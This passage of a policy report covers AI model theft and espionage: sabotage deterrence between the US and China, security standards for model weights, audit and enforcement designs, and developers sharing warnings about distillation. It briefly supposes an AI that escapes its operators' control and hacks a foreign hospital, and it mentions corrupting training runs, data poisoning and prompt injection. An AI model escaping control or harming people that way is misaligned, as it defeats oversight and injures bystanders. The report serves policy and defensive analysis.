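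Even in 2016, FireEye often could not tell commercial espionage from military espionage. Chinese hackers had collected files on navigation software, which has both commercial and military uses, and FireEye could not classify such thefts without knowing who would use the data. Thefts of AI models are even harder to classify for the same reason.

### The argument for letting rivals look

Some spying can make a rivalry safer, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may assume the worst and rush its own programme or attack first.

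In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and some intelligence estimates projected that it would soon have hundreds. Photographs from the first American spy satellites helped correct this belief, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. In 1972, the two countries agreed in their first arms control treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of checking compliance. In effect, they protected a form of spying because it let each side trust the other to keep to the treaties' limits.

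Estimates of the lead in the AI race are uncertain too. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese leaders might take more risks to catch up if they believed the gap was two years than if they believed it was one.

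Spying on a rival helps most when a government is already alarmed, and it can provoke sabotage when the government is not. Suppose a government would sabotage its rival's programme if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the rival was close to a decisive breakthrough. If it guessed 20 percent, it would go ahead, although perfect intelligence would show in four cases out of five that it had no need to. If it guessed 5 percent, it would not, but perfect intelligence would lead it to sabotage the programme in one case out of twenty.

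A satellite photograph of a missile also does not give the photographer a missile, whereas someone who gains access to an AI developer's servers to see how capable a model is may be able to copy it. A rule could in theory permit spies to learn a model's test scores or the size of a training run while forbidding them to take weights and methods. But a victim that found an intruder in its network would have no way of knowing which the intruder had come for. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) describes this problem for hacking in general. States break into one another's networks partly to defend themselves, but the target can reasonably see the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

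Less intrusive methods avoid some of this danger. Satellites can photograph data centres and the power stations that supply them, and analysts can track shipments of chips. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so Americans can study those without spying. But none of these sources would reveal an unpublished training method that gets far better results from the same hardware.

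### Mutual sabotage

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from the fear that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state, or lose control of its system with disastrous results for everyone. Rivals that expected either outcome would have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded.

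States would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. They could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every major state knows that its rivals can do this, each should be deterred from trying to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers. They recommend making this situation more stable by communicating clearly about how a conflict would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

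This strategy depends on spying, since a state that cannot see its rival's progress does not know when to act. It therefore conflicts with an effective ban on espionage. It also conflicts to some extent with the strongest security levels, because a data centre that no foreign service can enter is harder to spy on and to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do want tight security against terrorists and other non-state groups.

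Critics doubt that governments could reliably monitor each other's AI progress. In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argued that intelligence agencies could easily miss a rival's breakthrough or wrongly conclude that one had occurred. Agencies can count chips, but a better algorithm may matter more, and progress could come faster than analysts can report it. A false report of a breakthrough could start a conflict.

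The nuclear analogy is also weak in that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while the sabotage strategy would require a government to strike first, based on a judgement about what its rival might soon achieve. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised such concerns in a 2025 commentary, including the danger of escalation. If sabotage only delayed the project, the rival could rebuild it in a safer place and retaliate in the meantime.

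A defender of the strategy can answer that these dangers exist whether or not anyone endorses it. If states would sabotage a rival they feared, it is better for them to discuss the threshold than to discover it by accident. That is a good argument for discussing limits, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to enforce them. A state can privately keep the option of sabotage without basing its policy on it.

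### Smaller promises

Rivals might agree not to sabotage each other's AI facilities even if they would not agree to stop spying. India and Pakistan signed a comparable agreement in 1988, promising not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites each January since 1992, despite several armed conflicts. The agreement does not cover espionage, which may be one reason it has lasted.

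A promise not to sabotage data centres would be easier to check than a promise not to steal files, because physical damage is easier to notice than copying. Subtle sabotage would still be hard to detect, since engineers may mistake corrupted training data for their own error. Both sides would also have to give up the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider stabilising. Each government has to decide whether it fears a rival's breakthrough more than an attack on its own data centres. The United States has more to lose from sabotage because it has more of the leading companies, but it would also be giving up a way to slow China down.

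A channel for reporting incidents requires even less of rivals, because neither side has to stop doing anything. If an AI system hacked a foreign hospital after escaping its operators' control, the operators' government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. A government could also warn its rival that criminals had stolen a dangerous model, though it would have to admit a serious security failure. The main risk is that nobody answers, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying.

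The two governments could also share practices for stopping theft by criminals and terrorists. They have done something similar with nuclear material, since neither wanted terrorists to obtain a bomb, whatever they thought of each other's arsenals. The White House fact sheet from the 2015 visit includes an agreement to hold a yearly dialogue on nuclear security, and a joint training centre opened in Beijing the following March.

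For AI, such cooperation would best cover basic measures, such as limiting how many employees can access a model's weights. Sharing details of how a company detects skilled hackers would help the other country's intelligence services break in. Security advice would do little about the misuse of models whose weights are published, because criminals can download them without stealing anything. The two sides would therefore also need to discuss which models are safe to publish, a subject on which Chinese developers and American companies that keep their weights private have different commercial interests.

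These promises would not cover most state theft, but each government could want them for its own protection without having to trust the other very much.

### The 2026 summits

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue planned for November, according to CBS News. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

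Trump made clear that cooperation would be limited, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to a country that was behind. These remarks were about slowing development and sharing technology, so they did not rule out an agreement on theft. The two governments announced commitments on AI, but none covered distillation or the theft of models or research.

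Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). 24 Chasa reported that Trump favoured wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. The two agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries.

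Trump sounded less cooperative about AI when he spoke to the wider group of APEC leaders. He promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it, while Xi urged the leaders to keep technology development open, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi's call for openness fits China's position on distillation, but it also reflects its opposition to American chip controls. The US had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

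The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Yet the published accounts of what the two presidents told each other about AI cover safety, human control and cooperation and do not mention theft, though the presidents may have discussed it in private.

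In 2015, a threat of sanctions shortly before a summit produced a promise within weeks. In 2026, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over distillation two months before Xi's visit, but no public promise followed. Washington had more to lose this time because it wanted China to restore shipments of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and both sides wanted to preserve their trade truce. China also had less reason to make a promise about conduct it was defending as legitimate.

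The September summit extended the truce only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi planned to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. All G20 members had endorsed the pledge against commercial theft in 2015.

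## Shared security standards for AI developers

Existing pledges against commercial theft do little to protect AI research, so developers depend mainly on their own defences. Allied governments that want those defences to be equally strong need a common written standard that outsiders can test developers against. Several bodies have published candidates, but most don't specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

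### What a standard has to specify

A useful standard specifies the assets it covers. If it mentions only "the model", a developer may guard the finished weights and forget the checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The last checkpoint may be almost as good as the final model. The standard also has to specify the kind of attacker developers should prepare for. Otherwise, two companies could both follow a rule to "secure the weights" when one has planned for amateurs and the other for a foreign intelligence service.

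A shared security standard needs controls, such as encryption or limits on access, and a test of whether they work. It also has to specify who may see the results. Customers and foreign partners want to know whether a developer passed, but the full report describes every weakness the testers found.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares two ways of writing controls. Prescriptive rules specify exactly what a company must do, while outcome-based rules set a goal, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers away from model weights, and let the company choose the means. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but they can lead companies to comply on paper without improving security, and they fit some sites badly. A rule that requires a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense on an open university campus, where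 better locks on one building would do more. Outcome-based rules avoid this problem, but they require someone competent to judge whether each company's plan is good enough.

### How an auditor checks one rule

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to ASIS, the code calls for a registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights, and for measures that prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage. For example, a developer could let at most 20 people copy the weights of its best model, require a second person to approve each copy, and prohibit copies to unmanaged devices.

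An auditor would start by searching the company's storage, including backups, for files large enough to contain the weights, and compare the results with the registry. An unregistered copy is a failure even if nobody has stolen it. The auditor would then take the list of permissions from the storage system, because a list that managers keep by hand may be out of date. If 20 engineers have permission, but seven administrators can grant it to themselves and three automated programs can copy the files, the auditor would count 30 and the company would fail.

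Sampling the records of past copying can expose careless habits, but a thief needs only one copy, so software has to match every copy with an approval. Suppose the system logged 1,000 copies in a year and 50 of them lacked a second approval. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of the 50 about 96 percent of the time. If only one copy lacked a second approval, the same sample would miss it 94 percent of the time.

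The auditor can also test the rule by having someone with an ordinary engineer's account try to copy a harmless file of the same size to an unmanaged laptop. The company passes if its systems block the transfer and its security team responds within the time the standard allows. Passing shows only that the rule worked against that attempt on that day. An intruder who knows of an undisclosed flaw in the storage software might still succeed.

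Auditors have no agreed specification for many of the more demanding controls. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4 with a selection of existing standards. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and programs use model weights, running automated attempts to steal the weights, and vetting investors.

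### The main texts

In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover a system's life from design to maintenance and warn that attackers may try to acquire model weights. They are voluntary and include no audit. In April 2024 the NSA and its Five Eyes partners added advice for organisations that run AI systems built by others, including a recommendation to isolate the storage of weights.

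The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) made such advice into a voluntary code, which Britain meant to develop into an international standard. The code assigns tasks to particular groups. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), for example, only developers have to create an audit trail, while developers and the organisations that operate AI systems share responsibility for analysing threats.

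The European standards body ETSI adopted the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It builds on the British code and the 2023 guidelines, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard sets out 13 principles, one of which is to identify, track and protect assets. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms, which makes the standard much easier to audit than the 2023 guidelines.

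*A world first* (ETSI, 2026) calls ETSI's standard the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. The standard's introduction concentrates on threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material a model reads). Organisations analyse their own threats, and the standard sets no minimum class of attacker they must defend against, so a developer could conform without preparing for a foreign intelligence service.

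In July 2024 the US standards agency NIST advised developers of generative AI to protect model weights from unauthorised access and changes. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with a version for AI developers, and that December it released a preliminary draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. NIST has also written requirements meant to resist state hackers, in SP 800-172 (2021), but these protect sensitive government information held by contractors and don't address how to guard a model that has to answer millions of customers.

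The EU code comes closest to addressing state theft. Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. A developer that expects state attackers must therefore name them and explain how its measures would stop them. The Commission suggests RAND's report on model weights as one benchmark for developers.

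| Text | Assets | Attacker | Controls | Test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | AI systems, including weights | None specified | General advice | None | Nobody |
| ETSI standard | AI models and systems | Each organisation analyses its own threats | Baseline requirements under 13 principles | Companion guide for assessing conformity | The organisation and its assessor |
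| NIST's AI work | Weights, data and software | No minimum for frontier developers | Recommended practices and draft control sets | None specific to frontier models | Depends on who adopts the controls |
| EU code | Weights and the infrastructure that holds them | Each developer names its own | Listed measures or equivalent alternatives | Developer's report and any outside security reviews | The EU's AI Office |

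None of these texts requires every frontier developer to withstand a leading intelligence service. The EU code has some legal weight because developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code could shape expectations of developers worldwide.

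The EU's security commitment covers models and physical infrastructure, so a developer could comply with it while its researchers discussed an unpublished training method in a café. The levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed for algorithmic secrets would help fill this gap, but they describe only what protection would require, not who should provide it. A company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its model weights and only the second for its algorithmic secrets. An agreement that required "SL4" would therefore need to specify whether that level applied to both.

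### What developers claim

Some developers have stated more explicitly than the standards do which attackers their security is meant to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. The policy's scope excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and insiders who had or could request lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service could fall under both exclusions.

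Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. It recommended SL4 only for models that could automate much of AI research. A state service could defeat security much stronger than SL2. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", a claim that does not cover states. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed controls and called for regular outside audits, but did not commit to a RAND level.

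The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and outsiders could rarely inspect the security they described. Mitch and colleagues reported that some developers had commissioned outside penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. They also found that developers' frameworks drew on a mix of standards, including SOC 2, under which an outside accountant checks a company's controls against general criteria. A developer can pass a SOC 2 audit without anyone testing whether a state could steal its weights.

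Better evidence of developers' security practices was still missing in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues guessed that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels in their paper. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the projects they considered, which suggests that the field still lacked an accepted way to check developers' claims. The ranking came from those experts, not from the authors whose employer sells such audits.

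No published audit appears to confirm that any frontier developer meets a particular RAND security level. The AI Office may know more, because developers that signed the EU code must tell the office which attackers they plan for. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, which includes this requirement, and Meta has refused to sign.

### Four ways to enforce a standard

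Mitch and colleagues studied American security rules in other industries, including nuclear power, electricity, chemicals and health care, to learn what makes companies comply. They counted seven regimes, although one of their lists contains eight. They also interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

Two US cases give good reason to distrust self-assessment. The health department at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess their own protection of patient data. When it began to audit them, it found widespread failures. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It now requires independent assessments for many contracts.

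Outside checks can fail too. The number of staff investigating breaches of patient data fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used for certification missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An AI regulator's job would be much easier in one respect, because it would have only a few frontier developers to inspect.

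Mitch and colleagues then designed three compliance regimes for AI and described a looser alternative. Under government enforcement, Congress would pass a law giving a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to inspect developers. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government hackers would test the defences of those with the most powerful models. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after about 78 days.

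This regime could set the highest standard because developers couldn't opt out, but it would also burden them most. Its proposed measure of risk would become less accurate as training methods improve. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, a developer could match a model at that threshold 16 months later with a quarter of the computing power, and the new model would fall into a lower tier.

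The US government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. A developer would hire an accredited assessor, and officials would authorise its models for perhaps two years at a time. Models that handle personal data would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, those for law enforcement or critical infrastructure SL4, and those for secret intelligence SL5. The government would at first struggle to find models that met the top tier, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Developers could also avoid the rules by declining government work. A similar programme for cloud computing has been so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't authorised.

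An industry certifier would be a consortium that writes the standard, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions or lose their certificates. Developers know their own systems, so their rules might be practical and easy to update, but they also have an interest in rules that are easy to meet. The American electricity industry ran a voluntary system for years, but some companies ignored parts of it. The industry body eventually asked Congress for the power to penalise them, and got it in 2005.

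Under self-regulation with government help, each developer would choose its own security measures, and government agencies would provide threat intelligence and expert testers and help write standards. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to cost developers the least but improve security only in some places.

| Model | Why developers would comply | Likely security, according to Mitch and colleagues | Prospects for recognition abroad |
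|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | Fines and suspended operations | High | Possible if regulators agree to accept each other's inspections |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to government contracts | Medium | Possible if other governments choose to rely on it when buying |
| Industry certifier | Reputation and pressure from peers | Medium to low | Easiest, since one body can certify in many countries |
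| Self-regulation with government help | Commercial self-interest | Low | Poor, since there is no certificate to recognise |

The security ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there was too little public data to establish which existing regime produces the best security. In their cases, independent checks appear to matter more than whether a government or an industry body runs the regime, provided that whoever runs it can punish failure.

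### Recognition across borders

If Britain and the United States each demand their own audit, a developer with data centres in both countries must open its systems to two teams of inspectors. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's audit. This saves money and exposes sensitive systems to fewer people, but each country then depends on the other's auditors.

About 30 countries already recognise one another's security certificates for ordinary computer products, such as firewalls and operating systems, under the Common Criteria arrangement, which began in 1998. In 2014 the members limited general recognition largely to lower levels of testing and to products tested against jointly written requirements. Governments could probably agree on something similar for AI at SL2 or SL3. For SL4, which is meant to stop state intelligence services, they are more likely to want their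 own experts to do the testing or at least watch it.

ETSI's standard is the most promising shared text for basic security. ETSI members had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Serbia, which is outside the EU, adopted the standard in March, according to the catalogue entry *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) from ISS, its standards body. A shared text makes mutual recognition easier but does not guarantee it, because two countries can adopt identical requirements and still distrust each other's auditors.

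The EU code would be harder to use this way because each developer chooses which attackers it defends against. Two companies can both meet their commitments with very different levels of protection. Allies that wanted to rely on the code would first have to agree on a minimum level of attacker that every developer must defend against.

### Cost, delay and outdated rules

Security costs money and slows research. The expense falls hardest on small companies. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees told American officials or industry groups that security rules were a serious barrier to defence work. Frontier developers can afford auditors, so lost time matters more to them than money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their first two levels for protecting secrets add little work and that the third still suits an ordinary company. The top two would probably change how researchers work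 together day to day.

If stricter security slowed research by 5 percent, a developer would lose about five weeks over two years. If a theft would erase a one-year lead, the new measures would have to cut the chance of theft over those two years by about ten percentage points to make up for the delay. This calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which is the main reason for governments to demand more security than developers would choose.

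A strict standard could also help Chinese developers, who would not have to follow it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, replies that weak security helps China too. He considers it unrealistic to expect companies to defend themselves against a determined state, and cites a report by the security firm Gladstone AI that described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and keep the most dangerous ones in government-audited data centres, with some public money to pay for the security.

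Tiers are a good answer to the general complaint about cost, since most AI companies would face few new duties, but they help frontier developers less. Arnold would treat a frontier developer's most sensitive models and methods as state secrets, which would severely limit what its researchers could publish and whom it could hire. A standard that began with basic controls and independent tests would burden developers less and at least show how far they are from stopping state espionage.

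Another objection is that standards fall out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and some plants found it irrelevant. AI changes much faster. NIST has begun publishing very early drafts to save time, but Mitch and colleagues warn that moving too quickly could lock in poor methods before better ones emerge.

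Standards bodies can reduce this problem by keeping the goal stable and letting the controls change. The EU code lets developers replace many of its listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose. It also generally requires them to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. International bodies can also act fairly quickly. ETSI adopted its standard just over ten months after Britain published its code.

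### Audits as a source of leaks

An audit can create documents that are valuable to spies. The EU code requires developers to submit a report that describes their security measures and explains how those measures meet their goal. The report must also describe, at a high level, each model's architecture and training method, and the techniques the developer plans to use over the following six months. Developers must send it to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Anyone who broke into the AI Office could learn about several developers' research plans and defences at once.

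The code of practice allows developers to use a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, and high-level descriptions are less useful to spies than the software for a training run. But the risk grows with each government that receives a copy. Under mutual recognition, partner governments would need only the auditor's conclusion, the date and the standard applied. The detailed findings could stay on the developer's premises, where accredited inspectors could read them without taking copies.

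A foreign intelligence service could recruit inspectors, so audits should limit what they learn. The weight-copying audit did this by having testers use a harmless file, so they never had to open the real weights. Inspectors can also check who is able to copy a model without knowing how it was trained. Protection for algorithmic secrets is harder to audit without revealing any, because the auditor has to know roughly what a secret is to recognise it in a chat message. A developer could mark documents containing secrets and let the auditor trace the marks, but the auditor would miss an unmarked message that gave a secret away.

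### When open models are nearly as good

The EU code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This is a partial concession to the argument that guarding weights closely is pointless when anyone can download capable models for free.

The exemption makes sense when a thief would gain nothing from the weights, but it can be hard to tell which model is more capable. A private model may be worse than a public one at most tasks but much better at finding software flaws, and a foreign intelligence service would still want it. The exemption includes no method for ranking such models.

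A weaker model can also reveal a better training method. Suppose a developer uses a new technique to train a small model that is slightly worse than the best public model but costs a tenth as much to train. The exemption could apply even though a thief might work out part of the technique from the weights and use it to train a much larger model. A better rule would exempt a model only if its weights reveal no valuable secrets.

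Open models limit how long strict protection of a leading model is worthwhile. If open models catch up in a year, stealing the leading model's weights saves a rival at most a year, and less with each month that passes. A year can matter greatly in military or cyber operations, but it would still be hard to justify spending five years on an isolated data centre to protect one model. The investment makes more sense for a developer that expects to stay ahead and can keep each new model there until open models catch up.

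## Joint counter-espionage and staff vetting

A security standard prepares a developer for attackers in general, but an intelligence service sometimes knows about a particular attack because it reads the attackers' messages or has an informant among them. If the target is a company in another country, the service has to decide how much to disclose and to whom.

Governments already warn each other this way. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which had access to a Russian hacking group's network, watched the group break into the US State Department and alerted the Americans, according to a 2018 investigation by the Dutch news outlets de Volkskrant and Nieuwsuur. Dutch officials were reportedly angry when American officials later told journalists that a Western ally had helped, because hackers can learn from such remarks that they are being watched.

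### How a warning reaches a foreign developer

Suppose GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reads messages showing that a state hacking group has the password of an engineer at an AI developer in California. Before GCHQ can share this, an analyst has to write a version of the report that does not reveal how GCHQ knows. Naming the engineer gives little away, but including the exact time the hackers discussed the password could reveal to them which channel GCHQ is reading. If another country supplied part of the intelligence, it normally has to agree to the release too.

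GCHQ would usually pass the report to an American agency, and the FBI would then contact the company. This respects American authority over American territory but adds another round of legal review. US agencies generally hide the names of Americans in intelligence reports, so an official has to approve the release of the engineer's name.

If some of the warning stays classified, the developer needs an employee with a security clearance to receive it. Gekker and colleagues note that companies without suitable vetting cannot see classified threat intelligence. Clearing only the head of security may not be enough, because that person cannot pass the details to uncleared engineers who run the login system.

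The warning also has to include details the engineers can search for, such as a network address or the name of a stolen account, so that they can check their records in minutes. A general warning that a foreign state wants their model's weights doesn't give them anything to look for. A thief with a good connection can copy a large model in under a day, so a warning held in review for a week may help only against the next attempt.

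GCHQ would want to hear what the company found, since the same hackers may be inside other networks. The company's lawyers may hesitate, partly because its records contain customers' personal data and privacy law may restrict sending them abroad. A company listed on an American stock exchange generally has to disclose a serious breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, and it does not bind foreign courts.

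In early 2026 the United States still had no dedicated channel for AI developers to exchange warnings. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed an information sharing and analysis centre, the kind of body banks and power companies already use for this purpose. In February 2026 an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA said there was no timeline for creating the centre, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China.

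In November the Justice Department announced a task force, which includes FBI members, to counter the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six tasks, which mostly concern coordinating investigations and setting enforcement priorities and do not include warning companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum arrangement

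Developers can also warn each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

The report relied on unnamed sources. According to the fuller text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD described the arrangement as a public announcement and wrote that the companies would report Chinese theft publicly, which goes further than Bloomberg's account.

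The companies want to detect distillation, identify who is responsible and stop it. Suppose OpenAI notices 500 accounts that connect through the same proxy service and send nearly identical questions. It could give Anthropic their network addresses and "hashes" of the questions. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so Anthropic could search its own records for matching codes without OpenAI revealing what its customers wrote. Hash matching is easy to evade because changing one word produces a different code. Detection based on descriptions of how the accounts behave is harder to evade, but sharing those descriptions reveals more about each company's business.

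The reported arrangement covers distillation, but the reports don't mention break-ins or employees recruited by a foreign service. Amazon and Meta also belong to the Forum, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out. A distiller blocked by several members could turn to a developer that doesn't receive the warning.

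The known results are modest. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that members had to be cautious even when discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, he said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba began 16 days after Bloomberg's report and lasted six weeks. It is not publicly known whether information from another company helped Anthropic notice it.

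Sharing account data will also do little against a newer method of distillation, buying other people's conversations with a model, because the buyer never needs an account with the developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that direct attacks may be simple to stop but that these purchases are much harder to catch.

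### Whether competition law stands in the way

Meserole blamed antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on matters such as prices and output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. FDD notes that they made an exception for information that reveals business details or could affect prices, and data about customers' accounts can do both. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

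Current and former antitrust officials doubt that developers need special protection from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on security.

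The officials have the better argument on warnings about spies, because a stolen password or a hostile network address closely resembles the technical clues that the agencies approved sharing in 2014. The law is less clear about joint decisions to delay a release or restrict who can use a model. Officials also cannot promise that nobody else will sue, since private companies and state governments can bring their own cases. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

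The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would give companies a defence in such cases. They could exchange information about theft and distillation, or jointly delay a release after notifying the Justice Department. Supporters writing in Just Security disclose that their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

The bill has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, a company using the defence would have to prove that it shared information exclusively for security, with no more than an insubstantial part for other purposes. A rival could argue that the real motive was money, because stopping distillation also protects profits. US officials reportedly estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year. Second, the bill's main clause on theft covers only a few hostile states, including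 China, and entities that they own, control or direct. The US agencies have alleged only that the Chinese government probably knew of the distillation campaigns. A separate clause on unauthorised access "for the benefit of" such a state might cover the campaigns, but a court would have to decide.

An American exemption would not protect anyone from European or British competition law. If allied governments want developers in several countries to warn each other, their competition authorities need to issue compatible guidance.

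### What the Five Eyes services offer

In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes domestic security services made a rare joint public appearance in California and published five principles for technology companies. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. A year later the five countries issued joint guidance called Secure Innovation, based on an earlier British campaign.

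Under the principles, companies should know the threats they face and secure their business environment, products, partnerships and growth. For example, a start-up should make one senior person responsible for security, identify its most valuable assets, and find out who is behind an investor before sharing confidential information. The guidance is free and requires no security clearance to read.

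Secure Innovation covers much more than the Forum's reported arrangement, including investors, travel and staff, and it reaches thousands of small companies that the Forum does not. But it is general advice written in advance, so a developer can learn from it that foreign services recruit engineers, but not that one of its own engineers met an intelligence officer last month. That would take a specific warning, which neither the guidance nor the arrangement obliges an intelligence service to give.

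### Who would be checked

A developer does not need to vet everyone equally. The most sensitive posts belong to people who can copy a leading model's weights, administrators who can give themselves that access, and researchers who know the most valuable unpublished methods. Including the researchers adds many more people to the list, because a research team has to discuss its methods to make progress.

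Ordinary employers check criminal records and previous jobs. A government clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and sometimes mental health treatment, and a false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues propose either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or borrowing a few elements, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Their experts ranked this vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities.

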